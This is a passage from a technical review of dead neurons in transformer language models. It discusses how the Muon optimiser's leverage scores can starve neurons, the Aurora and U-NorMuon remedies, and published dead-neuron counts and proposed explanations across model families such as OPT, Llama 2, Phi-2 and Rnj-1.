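where η is the learning rate. PQᵀ is called the polar factor of M. Computing the decomposition exactly is slow, so Muon approximates the polar factor with a short series of matrix multiplications.

This step gives every direction equal weight, but it does not treat every neuron equally. The distance that neuron i's weights move depends on the length of row i of PQᵀ. Dewulf and colleagues describe this with the row's leverage score,

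ℓᵢ = ‖Pᵢ‖²

where Pᵢ is row i of P. This is also the squared length of row i of PQᵀ, because multiplying by Qᵀ only rotates the row. P has n columns of length one, so the leverage scores add up to n and their average is n/m. Each score lies between 0 and 1. In a layer with four times as many neurons as the token's vector has coordinates, the average is 0.25, but one neuron could have a score of 0.9 and another 0.0001.

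If the rows of a square or wide matrix are linearly independent, every leverage score is exactly 1 and every row moves the same distance. The problem Dewulf and colleagues describe is therefore specific to tall matrices.

### How a neuron falls behind

A neuron with small gradients has a short row Mᵢ in the momentum. Since Mᵢ = PᵢΣQᵀ and no singular value is below σₙ, the length of Mᵢ is at least σₙ‖Pᵢ‖. Rearranging gives the bound in *Aurora*:

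ℓᵢ ≤ ‖Mᵢ‖² / σₙ²

If the row is short compared with the smallest singular value, the neuron's update must be short too. Here is an invented layer with four neurons and token vectors of length two.

| Neuron | Row of the momentum | Row of Muon's update | Leverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.36 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.64 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.999) | 0.9975 |
| 4 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.050) | 0.0025 |

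The columns of this momentum matrix are at right angles, so its singular values are the columns' lengths, 5 and about 2.0025, and Muon divides each column by its length. The average leverage score is 0.5, and neuron 4's is 0.5% of that. Muon makes the two directions equal in size, but neurons 3 and 4 share a direction, so neuron 4's update is still a twentieth as long as neuron 3's, the same ratio as between their rows in the momentum.

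If neuron 3's gradient is zero instead, the second column has a length of only 0.1, and dividing by it gives neuron 4 an update of length 1, the longest possible. A neuron with small gradients therefore gets a small update only when other neurons have strong gradients in the same directions. That seems likely in a tall matrix, where thousands of neurons share a smaller number of directions.

The bound covers a single step. For the neuron to stay behind, its small updates must also keep its gradients small. Dewulf and colleagues propose such a feedback loop, and the gradients of a gated layer suggest how it could work. In a SwiGLU layer, neuron i has two sets of input weights, wᵢ for the gate and uᵢ for the other projection, and its value is

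hᵢ = SiLU(wᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x)

With g as the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output, and vᵢ as the neuron's output weights, the gradients are:

- for uᵢ: (vᵢ·g) SiLU(wᵢ·x) x
- for wᵢ: (vᵢ·g) (uᵢ·x) SiLU′(wᵢ·x) x
- for vᵢ: hᵢ g

The gradient for each set of weights depends on the size of the other two. If all three are a tenth as long as those of a typical neuron, each gradient is roughly a hundredth of the usual size. The leverage score depends on the square of the gradient, so it could be about 10,000 times lower. The other neurons keep learning, and weight decay shrinks the weak neuron further if its updates are too small to offset the decay.

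AdamW is much less vulnerable to this loop because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. A neuron whose gradients are a hundred times smaller than its neighbours' still gets updates of about the same size. This does not help a ReLU neuron that never fires, since its gradient is exactly zero.

### Weak neurons in the training runs

Dewulf and colleagues trained transformers with 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. In these runs, a neuron counts as dead if its gradients and updates stay small, whether or not it fires.

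With Muon, the leverage scores formed two groups, one near the average of n/m and one near zero. After some instability at the start of training, the distribution barely changed. Neurons with low scores also had short rows in the momentum matrix, as the bound suggests. Dewulf and colleagues take this correlation as a sign that the bound is tight, but the scores could rise with row length and still be far below the bound.

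To test whether unequal updates were responsible, they used a variant called U-NorMuon, which computes the same polar factor but rescales each row of a tall matrix's update to the same length. With this variant, the group of neurons with leverage scores near zero disappeared, and all scores were close to the average.

The rows of the momentum also became more nearly equal in size as training went on, so the rescaling had less and less to correct. U-NorMuon does not alter the gradients directly, so this is good evidence for the loop, in which neurons that get full-sized updates develop full-sized gradients. The output weights also support this. U-NorMuon treats the wide output matrix exactly as Muon does, yet the updates to different neurons' output weights were uneven with Muon and tended to be even with U-NorMuon.

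The main runs used SwiGLU, but Dewulf and colleagues repeated them with ReLU², the square of ReLU, and no gate. They show the leverage scores of all 5,632 neurons in layer 12 of the 1.1-billion-parameter model. With Muon, many scores collapsed early and never recovered, while with U-NorMuon they stayed even.

ReLU² outputs exactly zero for every negative input, so one could have counted the neurons that never fire in these models. The published results give leverage scores instead. A ReLU² neuron with a very low score may never fire on any text, or it may fire weakly. The slope of ReLU² is 2z for a positive input z, so a neuron that fires weakly also gets little gradient.

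### A different test for released models

Dewulf and colleagues then looked for dead neurons in models that other developers had trained with Muon. They had only the finished models, so they could not follow neurons through training. Instead, they froze the weights, ran text through the model for 1,000 steps and accumulated the momentum as if training were continuing. They counted a neuron as dead on a dataset if it met all of these conditions:

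- its leverage score was below 1% of the average in the momentum for the gate weights
- its leverage score was below 1% of the average in the momentum for the other input weights
- its activation was below 5% of the layer's median

They measured activation as a root mean square, the square root of the average squared value. They took the thresholds from their own training runs, where those thresholds accurately separated dead neurons from the rest.

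This test differs from counting neurons that never fire. Leverage is a squared length, so a neuron with 1% of the average score still gets updates about a tenth as long as typical ones. A neuron that fires very rarely can also count as dead. One that fires on one token in 10,000 stays above the 5% limit only if its activation when it fires is at least five times the layer's median.

The test also cannot count more than half of a layer's neurons as dead, because every dead neuron must be below the layer's median. In the OPT layers where more than 70% of neurons never fire, the median would be zero, so no neuron could be below 5% of it and the test would count none as dead. A low count could therefore mean that either few or most neurons are inactive.

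### Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2

Rnj-1, from Essential AI, has 8.3 billion parameters and GeGLU layers, which are like SwiGLU layers but use GELU. Laguna-XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 33.4 billion parameters. Most feed-forward layers in such a model consist of many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so Laguna-XS.2 uses about 3 billion parameters per token. Only its first feed-forward layer is an ordinary one, with 8,192 neurons.

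| Dataset | Kind of text | Dead in Rnj-1 (of 524,288) | Dead in Laguna-XS.2's first layer (of 8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 5,633 | 2,341 |
| Nemotron-CC v2, high-quality part | Filtered web text | 5,628 | 2,340 |
| Nemotron-CC-Code | Code | 5,626 | 2,340 |
| UltraData-Math | Mathematics questions and answers | 5,627 | 2,338 |

About 1.1% of all neurons in Rnj-1 are dead by this test, compared with 28.6% of those in the first layer of Laguna-XS.2. The dead neurons in Rnj-1 are mostly in the early layers, as in OPT. Beyond layer ten, fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in each layer are dead.

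Dewulf and colleagues write that a large portion of Rnj-1's early neurons are dead, and they plot the share for each layer. Assuming that the model has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, which would give the right total number of neurons, the dead neurons make up only about 3% of the first ten layers together. No layer's share could be more than about 34%, even if that layer contained all the dead neurons.

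#### The same neurons on every kind of text

Of the dead neurons in Rnj-1, 99.7% were dead on all four datasets. A neuron that responded only to something specialised, such as a programming keyword, might have seemed dead on other text but should have become active on code. Dewulf and colleagues conclude that these neurons contribute little to the model in general. Being inactive on all four datasets is stronger evidence for this than being inactive on one mixed probe set, although the datasets cover only these kinds of text.

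The four counts for Rnj-1 differ by at most seven, and neurons tended to pass both the leverage and activation tests or fail both. This suggests that the dead neurons in this model are a distinct group rather than the low end of a continuous range. If activity tapered off gradually, many neurons would lie close to the thresholds and a change of text would move some of them across, so the counts would probably vary more.

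The later layers were an exception. Some of their neurons had low leverage but high activation, so they were active even though they received little gradient. These neurons may represent stable features that no longer need to change during training. Dewulf and colleagues acknowledge that such neurons are hard to distinguish from dead ones in a finished model, and describe their check of released models as preliminary.

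#### No dead neurons in the experts

Each expert in Laguna-XS.2 has fewer neurons than the token's vector has coordinates, so its input matrix is wide. Muon should give all of the expert's neurons updates of equal length, and Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in any of the experts. This fits their explanation well, since the experts and the first layer are in the same model and were trained on the same data.

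However, the only tall layer in Laguna-XS.2 is also its first layer. Dead neurons are most common in early layers in other models too, including ones trained without Muon, so the experts may have none because they come later. A mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary feed-forward layer in the middle would be a better test. If the shape of the matrix matters most, that layer should have dead neurons while the experts around it have none.

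The shape of the matrix can't be the whole explanation, because the bound applies equally to tall matrices at any depth, while nearly all of Rnj-1's dead neurons are in the first ten layers. Something else must make certain early neurons weak, and Muon may then keep them weak. Muon also can't explain the dead neurons in OPT, because Meta released those models in 2022, two years before Muon appeared.

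### Does reviving the neurons help?

At 340 million parameters, U-NorMuon reached a validation loss (the prediction error on held-out text) of 2.561, compared with 2.591 for Muon. This difference corresponds to about 3% lower perplexity. NorMuon, an earlier variant that rescales the rows of all matrices using a running average of their lengths, reached 2.577.

These losses alone do not show that dead neurons had been making the model worse. Rescaling also changes the updates of healthy neurons, and other changes to Muon can lower the loss just as much. In a separate comparison, Dewulf and colleagues lowered Muon's loss from 2.607 to 2.577 by replacing a crude approximation of the polar factor with an exact calculation. Some of the difference between optimisers may also come from tuning or chance, since two of the variants they tested have the same listed settings but differ in loss by 0.013.

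Dewulf and colleagues designed their own optimiser, Aurora, to combine rows of equal norm with an accurate polar factor. Rescaling the rows of a polar factor generally stops its columns being at right angles, so Aurora alternates between rescaling the rows and computing the polar factor. It usually does this two or three times and always finishes with the polar factor. They report that Aurora prevented neuron death in all their experiments.

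Average accuracy on eight benchmarks does not clearly follow the number of dead neurons.

| Optimiser | 340M model | 1.1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 45.6% | 56.0% |
| NorMuon | 45.7% | 55.1% |
| U-NorMuon | 45.8% | 55.5% |
| Aurora | 46.4% | 57.2% |

U-NorMuon eliminated dead neurons but scored slightly below Muon at 1.1 billion parameters. Aurora's lead over Muon at that size comes almost entirely from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where Aurora scored 38.8% and Muon 29.7%. On the other seven benchmarks, their averages are within 0.1 percentage points. Cetin and colleagues also found little benefit from reviving dead neurons.

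Dewulf and colleagues varied the number of neurons per layer in the 340-million-parameter design and found that Aurora's advantage in loss over Muon grew steadily with width. Since the leverage scores always add up to n, a wider layer has a lower average score, which may make it easier for neurons to fall behind. But they did not report how many neurons were dead at each width. They suspect that the dead fraction depends strongly on model size and on the scale of the starting weights, but give no measurements of either effect.

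The study also does not include a comparison with AdamW, which Muon often replaces. It shows that U-NorMuon leaves fewer dead neurons than Muon, but not whether Muon leaves more than AdamW.

### Independent results

Dewulf and colleagues are proposing a rival to Muon, so results from other researchers are especially useful. *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) compares Muon, NorMuon and Aurora using different training text and code. It also tests applying NorMuon's rescaling to only some of the matrices, with Muon used for the rest. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

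| Optimiser and matrices rescaled | 286M model | 1.38B model |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, none | 2.7311 | 2.3587 |
| NorMuon, attention only | 2.7319 | 2.3572 |
| NorMuon, feed-forward input only | 2.7258 | 2.3448 |
| NorMuon, feed-forward output only | 2.7260 | 2.3463 |
| NorMuon, all | 2.7248 | 2.3442 |
| Aurora | 2.7237 | 2.3435 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the feed-forward layers, where Dewulf and colleagues located the problem. For the output matrix, Zhang and Lin rescaled the columns, each of which holds one neuron's output weights. Equalising the updates to either the neurons' input weights or their output weights was therefore enough to produce most of the gain. One would expect this if weak input and output weights limit each other's growth.

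The gains are smaller than in *Aurora*, at about 0.007 for the smaller model and 0.015 for the larger one. In a separate run with 6.44 billion parameters, NorMuon lowered the loss by 0.013. Zhang and Lin measured loss and accuracy but not dead neurons, so they confirm that equalising updates helps without showing that it does so by keeping neurons alive.

Zhang and Lin's theory also gives a reason to doubt that equal updates are always better. They prove that in the worst case, NorMuon needs more steps than Muon by a factor proportional to the number of rows. The proof uses a problem in which one row has a much larger gradient than the others, so equal updates point away from the direction that would reduce the error fastest. In artificial problems with similarly uneven rows, NorMuon made less progress as the number of rows grew from 8 to 2,048, while Muon's progress hardly changed. Zhang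 and Lin therefore regard the success of equal updates in language models as unexplained, and neuron death is one possible explanation.

*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), from Stanford, repeats the claim in its review of related work, describing NorMuon and Aurora as methods that mitigate neural death in Muon. It cites the earlier papers and adds no new count of dead neurons.

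## Whether other model families show the pattern

Voita and colleagues found that many neurons in OPT are dead, that the dead neurons lie in the early layers, and that their share grows with model size. Another family could match OPT on the first finding but not the others, so each needs its own evidence. Testing the third requires counts of dead neurons at several sizes within one family, because models from different families differ in far more than size.

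### A count across five families

The broadest comparison comes from Singh and Sajjad, who were studying quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They suspected that the rounding might silence neurons, so they counted dead neurons at full and reduced precision. Besides the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, they tested Phi-2, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

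Their probe text was 10,000 yes-or-no questions, 9,000 online comments to label as toxic or not, 1,838 questions about everyday physical tasks, 5,000 commonsense reasoning items and a training set of film reviews. To save computation, they looked only at the first, middle and last blocks of each model. They counted a ReLU neuron as dead if its output was always zero, and a neuron with any other activation function as dead if its output always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. The table shows the share of dead neurons at 16-bit precision.

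| Model | Activation function | First block | Middle block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama 2 7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral 7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Phi-2 resembles OPT on the first two points, at least in the three blocks tested. The other models have almost no dead neurons by this rule. Llama 2 has 11,008 neurons per layer, so 0.05% is only five or six of them.

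The probe text is narrow, and adding other kinds of text could only lower these figures. Some of the dead neurons in Phi-2, for example, might fire on computer code or French. The near-zero counts for Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 are more robust, because almost every neuron's activation went outside ±0.1 even on this limited text.

Qwen2.5 is the only family that the study covers at two sizes. Under the study's rule, neither the 3-billion- nor the 7-billion-parameter model has any dead neurons, so comparing them gives little evidence about how the dead fraction changes with size.

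Quantisation hardly changed the counts. With 4-bit weights, the first-block share rose to 23.43% in OPT, or about 13 more neurons, and fell to 21.46% in Phi-2. Rounding the weights shifts every neuron's pre-activation slightly. If many silent neurons in OPT had been just short of firing, some should have fired on at least one token after the rounding. The nearly unchanged total suggests that most were not that close to firing, although it would also stay steady if about as many neurons stopped firing as started.

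### Is the activation function responsible?

Singh and Sajjad suggest that Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 have few dead neurons because they use SiLU. Phi-2 uses GELU, which is also smooth, yet the dead fraction in its first block is nearly as large as OPT's, so smoothness alone can't be the reason. If the activation function is responsible, the cause must be some difference between SiLU and GELU.

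One such difference is that a SiLU neuron's inputs must be much further below zero than a GELU neuron's for it to count as dead under the ±0.1 rule. The table applies the study's criteria to four invented neurons.

| Pre-activation over all tokens | With ReLU | With GELU | With SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −6 and −4 | dead | dead | dead |
| Between −3 and −2 | dead | dead | alive |
| Between −1 and −0.5 | dead | alive | alive |
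| Between −0.1 and 0.1 | alive | dead | dead |

The SiLU models could therefore contain many neurons like the second and third, which would never fire if the model used ReLU. A fairer test would be whether a neuron's pre-activation is above zero on any token. ReLU, GELU and SiLU all give a positive output exactly when their input is positive, so this test works the same for all three.

Some of the difference is probably real, though. When Mirzadeh and colleagues converted models to ReLU, the first-generation Llama 7B (originally SiLU) ended up with far fewer zero activations than Falcon 7B (originally GELU). The conversion barely changed the pre-activations, so those in Llama must already have been positive much more often than those in Falcon.

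That still does not show that SiLU is the cause. Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 also have gated feed-forward layers without biases, while OPT and Phi-2 have ungated layers with biases. SiLU, gating and the absence of biases always occur together in these five families, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Gating also complicates the count, because Singh and Sajjad recorded only the output of the activation function and not the second projection that multiplies it.

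Evidence from other models suggests that neither gating nor the lack of biases fully prevents dead neurons. Cetin and colleagues found many dead neurons in gated ReLU layers without biases, although they had trained those models with a penalty on activity. Dewulf and colleagues used a gradient-based test and found persistently weak neurons in SwiGLU models trained with Muon. A direct test of the activation function would compare models that are otherwise identical. Luo and colleagues have trained such models, with ReLU and SiLU versions at five sizes. Counting the neurons in these models whose gate input is never positive could help show how the activation function and model size each affect the share of dead neurons.

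A model with few dead neurons may still work well when most of its neurons are left out on each token. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) reports that Llama 2's performance hardly drops until more than 70% are left out. If the three blocks that Singh and Sajjad tested are typical, the model must rely on different neurons for different tokens, as T5 does.

Phi-2 has another sign of spare capacity. On the yes-or-no questions, Singh and Sajjad found 907,352 pairs of neurons with strongly correlated activations, compared with 21,644 in Llama 2. But dead neurons may account for some of these pairs. Correlation doesn't depend on the size of a signal, so two GELU neurons that always stay near zero can still be strongly correlated.

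### Shared neurons in Pythia's early layers

Pythia, a family of GELU models from the research group EleutherAI, would be a good place to look for a size trend. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to find out how many neurons it takes to recognise a property of a text, such as its language. For each property, they trained simple classifiers using at most k neurons from one layer, and lowered k from 256 to 1. If a classifier still works well with k = 1, a single neuron may represent the property.

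In the early layers, they looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms, such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified "social security" reliably, but the sum of three neurons' activations separated it almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. Each of the three also responded to other phrases, but these phrases mostly differed from neuron to neuron.

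Gurnee and colleagues call this superposition, which means representing more features than there are neurons. It suits word sequences because only one two-word sequence can end at a given token, so no two of these features are active at the same token. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 2.5 billion two-token sequences, far too many for each to have its own neuron.

This account differs from the one Voita and colleagues give for OPT. They think its early layers have enough neurons to dedicate some to single patterns. Both accounts could be partly right, since a layer could have dedicated neurons for common words and represent longer phrases with shared ones. But if Pythia's early layers have far more patterns to represent than neurons, it would be surprising if most of those neurons were unused.

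#### What the weights can show

Gurnee and colleagues also found an indirect sign of superposition in the weights. In theory, a neuron involved in superposition should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias, so that it stays inactive unless the input closely matches its pattern. They multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias and found that the products were much more negative in the early layers, mainly in the first quarter of the network.

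A neuron that never fires could have the same product of weight length and bias as one that does. Suppose one neuron has input weights of length 10 and a bias of −5, and another has input weights of length 1 and a bias of −50, so both products are −50. The first neuron has a positive pre-activation whenever the token's vector extends more than 0.5 in the direction of its input weights. The second needs the vector to extend more than 50, so it never fires if no token vector is longer than 45. Dividing the bias by the length of the weights, instead of multiplying them, would distinguish the two neurons.

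#### Size and the meaning of sparsity

Gurnee and colleagues report that representations become sparser on average as models grow, by which they mean that fewer neurons are enough to identify a property, not that more neurons output zero. In larger models, for example, fewer neurons were enough to identify programming languages and facts about people, while the number for parts of speech and compound terms was similar at every size.

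Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes behind these differences. Larger models learn rarer features, some of which get their own neurons. They may also split a broad feature into several narrow ones, such as separate neurons for capital letters in abbreviations, computer code and angry messages. More specialised neurons would fire less often, so splitting could make some appear dead on a small probe set. Gurnee and colleagues did not report how many neurons never activated, so their results do not answer any of the three questions for Pythia.

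#### An exact test for one layer

A researcher could test Pythia's first feed-forward layer for dead neurons by running every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in all, through the layer and checking whether each neuron's pre-activation is ever positive. This would cover every possible input to the layer. The attention and feed-forward layers in each Pythia block work in parallel on the same input, so the first feed-forward layer receives only the current token, with no information from the surrounding text.

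This would show exactly which neurons in that layer can never fire, without needing a probe set, and would take little computation even at all seven sizes.

The same shortcut does not work for later layers, where context matters and even a large sample can miss important patterns. Gurnee and colleagues examined one neuron in the second layer of the 70-million-parameter model on 300 million tokens. On a different set of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A 20-million-token probe set could easily contain few or none of the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly.

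### Activation frequencies in GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* comes closer to counting dead neurons. It mainly looks for neurons that reappear when the same model is trained from different random starting weights, but Gurnee and colleagues also recorded how often each neuron activated in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They used 100 million tokens of the Pile, five times as many as Voita and colleagues, and treated any value above zero as active.

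For a GELU neuron, this is the fair test described above, so the recorded data would be enough to calculate the dead fraction. The published text does not report that fraction. It plots activation frequencies, mainly to compare the neurons that reappear across training runs with others in the same layer.

In GPT-2, the neurons that fire very often are mostly in the first quarter of the network, whereas the living neurons in OPT's sparsest early layers rarely fire. GPT-2 is more like Wild and Anderson's six-layer model in this respect, since the first-layer neurons still in use in that model fired often. Most neurons in that layer were silent, however, so a layer can contain very active neurons and still have many dead ones.

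The paper also reports that at least 95% of neurons do not reappear across training runs, and that the pre-activations of these neurons are usually close to normally distributed. If the distribution stayed normal into the tail, a neuron would fire less than once per 100 million tokens on average only if its mean pre-activation were at least 5.6 standard deviations below zero. The published text does not give the means for individual neurons, so it is unclear whether any are that low.

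### Models with exact zeros

Some recent models again use activation functions that output exact zeros, which makes dead neurons much easier to count. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B uses one such function, ReLU². It has 24 ungated feed-forward layers with 21,504 neurons each, four attention layers, and 24 Mamba layers, which carry information along the text in a running state.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the model's hidden values were zero in *BitSparse*, while developing a way to save memory during training. Across 256 sequences of web text, totaling 1,048,576 tokens, an average of 92.73% were zero. For selected layers, the table gives the average share of zeros and the share in the sequence with the fewest. The dead fraction can't exceed the second figure, because a dead neuron outputs zero throughout every sequence.

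| Layer number in the full model | Average share of zeros | Active neurons on an average token | Upper limit on dead fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.18% | 606 | 96.73% |
| 3 | 93.35% | 1,430 | 92.35% |
| 10 | 95.90% | 882 | 95.43% |
| 27 | 86.49% | 2,905 | 84.08% |
| 32 | 91.60% | 1,806 | 90.23% |
| 47 | 96.16% | 826 | 93.83% |
| 51 | 93.57% | 1,383 | 87.89% |

Layer 1 is the sparsest of these, but layer 47 is almost as sparse, so high sparsity is not limited to the first half of the model. The upper limits are too high to show whether dead neurons are limited to the first half. Nobody appears to have published a count of dead neurons in Nemotron-H, though Zhu and colleagues could have counted them by adding only one yes-or-no entry per neuron to their measurement.

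BitSparse could make such counts routine. To save memory, it stores only the nonzero hidden values, plus one bit per position that records whether the value was zero. Combining these bits across all tokens in a training step would show which neurons fired at least once. Zhu and colleagues also trained a 162-million-parameter model, in which the share of zeros rose rapidly from about 50% to 82%. The same bits could show how much of that rise came from neurons that had stopped firing altogether.

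#### Models converted to ReLU

Researchers have also converted existing models to ReLU to speed them up. *ProSparse* provides ReLU versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and of MiniCPM-1B. The two Llama models would allow a strict count of dead neurons at two sizes of one family, but no dead-neuron counts seem to have been published for converted models.

A count of dead neurons in the ProSparse version of Llama 2 might reflect the conversion more than the original model, because ProSparse's penalty on activity may itself silence neurons. A similar penalty did so in the models of Cetin and colleagues. Some other conversions use a shifted ReLU, which outputs zero for small positive inputs as well as negative ones, so it can silence neurons that used to be weakly active. To separate inherited dead neurons from new ones, a researcher would need to run the same text through the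 original Llama 2 and check which neurons ever had a positive pre-activation.

### The counts side by side

OPT is the only released model family with evidence on all three points. There is also such evidence for Wild and Anderson's small models, but only from experiments that varied width and depth separately.

| Models | Dead neurons? | Mostly in early layers? | Larger share in larger models? |
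|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Yes, except in the 350M model | Yes | Yes, leaving out the 350M model |
| Wild and Anderson's models | Yes, on a small sample | Yes, especially the first layer | Rises with width, tends to fall with depth |
| Phi-2 | Yes, by the ±0.1 rule | Yes, among three blocks | Unknown |
| Llama 2 and Mistral | Almost none in three blocks | Too few to judge | Unknown |
| Qwen2.5 | None found in three blocks | Not applicable | None found at either size |
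| T5 | None in the one layer with a full count | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rnj-1 | Yes, by a gradient and activity test | Yes | Unknown |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Yes, by the same test | Yes, all in the first layer | Unknown |
| Pythia, GPT-2 and Nemotron-H | No published figure | Unknown | Unknown |

The next table gives the measured shares of dead neurons. Voita and colleagues show the shares for the remaining OPT sizes only as curves. The percentages are not directly comparable where the criterion or the probe text differs. A dash means that the optimiser or activation function is not part of the reported comparison.

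| Model | Activation function | Optimiser | Probe text | Criterion for "dead" | Dead fraction and layers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | ReLU | AdamW | Over 20 million tokens | Never fires | Over 70% in some layers of the first half | Voita and colleagues |
| OPT 350M | ReLU | AdamW | Over 20 million tokens | Never fires | None | Voita and colleagues |
| OPT 6.7B | ReLU | AdamW | Five task datasets | Never fires | 23.35% first, 0.24% middle, 0.14% last block | Singh and Sajjad |
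| Phi-2 (2.7B) | GELU | – | Five task datasets | Always within ±0.1 | 21.51% first, 0.00% middle, 0.01% last block | Singh and Sajjad |
| Llama 2 7B | SiLU, gated | – | Five task datasets | Always within ±0.1 | 0.05% first, 0.00% middle and last blocks | Singh and Sajjad |
| Mistral 7B | SiLU, gated | – | Five task datasets | Always within ±0.1 | 0.02% first, 0.00% middle and last blocks | Singh and Sajjad |
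| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU, gated | – | Five task datasets | Always within ±0.1 | 0.00% in first, middle and last blocks | Singh and Sajjad |
| T5-Base (220M) | ReLU | – | 409,600 tokens | Never fires | None in first encoder layer | Li and colleagues |
| Six-layer model, standard settings | ReLU | AdamW | 8,192 tokens | Never fires | About 87% first layer, 4% last, 30% overall | Wild and Anderson |
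| 1.5B model with L1 penalty | ReLU, gated | AdamW | About 1 million tokens | Never active in one training step | Over 30% overall; almost none with noise or a delayed penalty | Cetin and colleagues |
| Rnj-1 (8.3B) | GELU, gated | Muon | 1,000 steps on each of four datasets | Low leverage and low activation | About 1.1% overall, mostly in first ten layers | Dewulf and colleagues |
| Laguna-XS.2 (33.4B) | – | Muon | 1,000 steps on each of four datasets | Low leverage and low activation | About 28.6% in first layer, none in experts | Dewulf and colleagues |

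## Why the dead fraction might rise with model size

OPT is the only released family known to have a larger share of dead neurons in its larger models. A full explanation has to cover both why neurons in the early layers die and why a larger share of them die in larger models. Several of the five explanations below cover only one of these.

### Neurons left over

Voita and colleagues think that early layers have few concepts to represent for the number of neurons they contain. Later layers deal with meaning and reasoning, where possible concepts far outnumber neurons. As an explanation of dead neurons, this has four premises:

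1. Early layers mostly encode simple patterns, such as single words and short phrases.
2. The stock of these patterns is limited and does not grow with the model.
3. Beyond some width, a layer has enough neurons for all of them.
4. Neurons without a pattern fall silent.

The first three premises explain why a layer can reserve a neuron for one word, but not why an unused neuron should stop activating.

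In the simplest version of this explanation, if a layer has m neurons and needs K, the dead fraction is 1 − K/m when m is larger than K, and zero otherwise. A layer of the 66B model with 70% dead neurons has about 11,060 living ones. If the corresponding layer in every OPT model needed that many, the dead fractions would be as follows.

| OPT model | Neurons per layer | Predicted dead fraction |
|---|---|---|
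| 125M | 3,072 | 0% |
| 1.3B | 8,192 | 0% |
| 2.7B | 10,240 | 0% |
| 6.7B | 16,384 | 32% |
| 13B | 20,480 | 46% |
| 30B | 28,672 | 61% |
| 66B | 36,864 | 70% |

Singh and Sajjad's figure of 23.35% for the first layer of the 6.7B model is fairly close to the prediction, although they used different probe text and the 70% may belong to another layer. The prediction fails for the small models. Voita and colleagues report that only the 350M model has no dead neurons, so the 125M and 1.3B models must have some, even though their layers have fewer than 11,060 neurons. The number of neurons a layer needs must therefore grow with its width, but more slowly.

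#### Is the stock of patterns limited?

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* that the number of simple patterns does not grow with model size. They tracked how well six OPT models predicted particular tokens, using copies saved at different points in training. On tokens where the 1.3B model had stopped improving after a tenth of its training, larger models had also levelled off. These tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation.

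Xia and colleagues also generated text that the 125M model found more likely than the 30B model did. It was grammatical but often made little sense, as in "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". They suggest that small models already handle language well and that larger ones mostly add other kinds of knowledge. This supports the idea of a limited stock, but only indirectly, because they studied the models' predictions rather than what the early layers encode.

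The large number of short phrases is a problem for this premise. In Pythia's early layers, phrases share neurons, which suggests a shortage of neurons for them rather than a surplus.

#### The experiments with narrower layers

Wild and Anderson's retraining experiment is harder to reconcile with leftover neurons, because the narrower model again left about the same fraction of each layer unused. The cut also made the model perform worse, so the number of neurons it required may have changed, but that does not explain why the fraction stayed so similar in every layer.

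A neuron that responds to only one word should fire rarely, but the live neurons in the six-layer model's first layer fire often. That layer may have had more neurons than it needed, but not because each simple pattern had its own neuron.

Instead of dying, a surplus neuron could duplicate another neuron, as some in GPT-2 nearly do, or take over part of a broader pattern. Something in training must make dying the more common outcome.

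### A downward push during training

ReLU networks of many kinds lose neurons during training. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues credit a 2018 study by Evci with connecting the rate of loss to the learning rate. They also cite research on networks that learn a series of tasks, where a build-up of dead neurons is one proposed reason why such networks become worse at learning new ones. For language models, the explanation runs:

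1. Early in training, the gradient on average lowers the pre-activation of a neuron that fires.
2. ReLU passes back no gradient on tokens where the neuron is silent.
3. A neuron that is silent on all text can return only if its inputs change, and the inputs to the earliest layers change least.

Li and colleagues proved the downward push for a simple network at the start of training, and silent neurons get no gradient because ReLU is flat below zero. The third premise fits Wild and Anderson's first layer, where almost no silent neurons became active again. Together, the premises explain well why silent neurons collect in the early layers. But T5 also uses ReLU and became very sparse in training, and its first encoder layer has no dead neurons, so the push alone is not enough to produce them.

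None of the premises involves model size either. One could link them to size by assuming that neurons die at a steady rate per update, but then the smallest OPT model would have the most dead neurons, because it received 600,000 updates and the 66B model only 150,000.

Batch size should also make dead neurons less common in larger models. The 66B model's batches contain four times as much text as the 125M model's, so a neuron that fires on average once per million tokens, independently of its earlier firings, gets a gradient in about 86% of the 66B model's batches but about 39% of the 125M model's.

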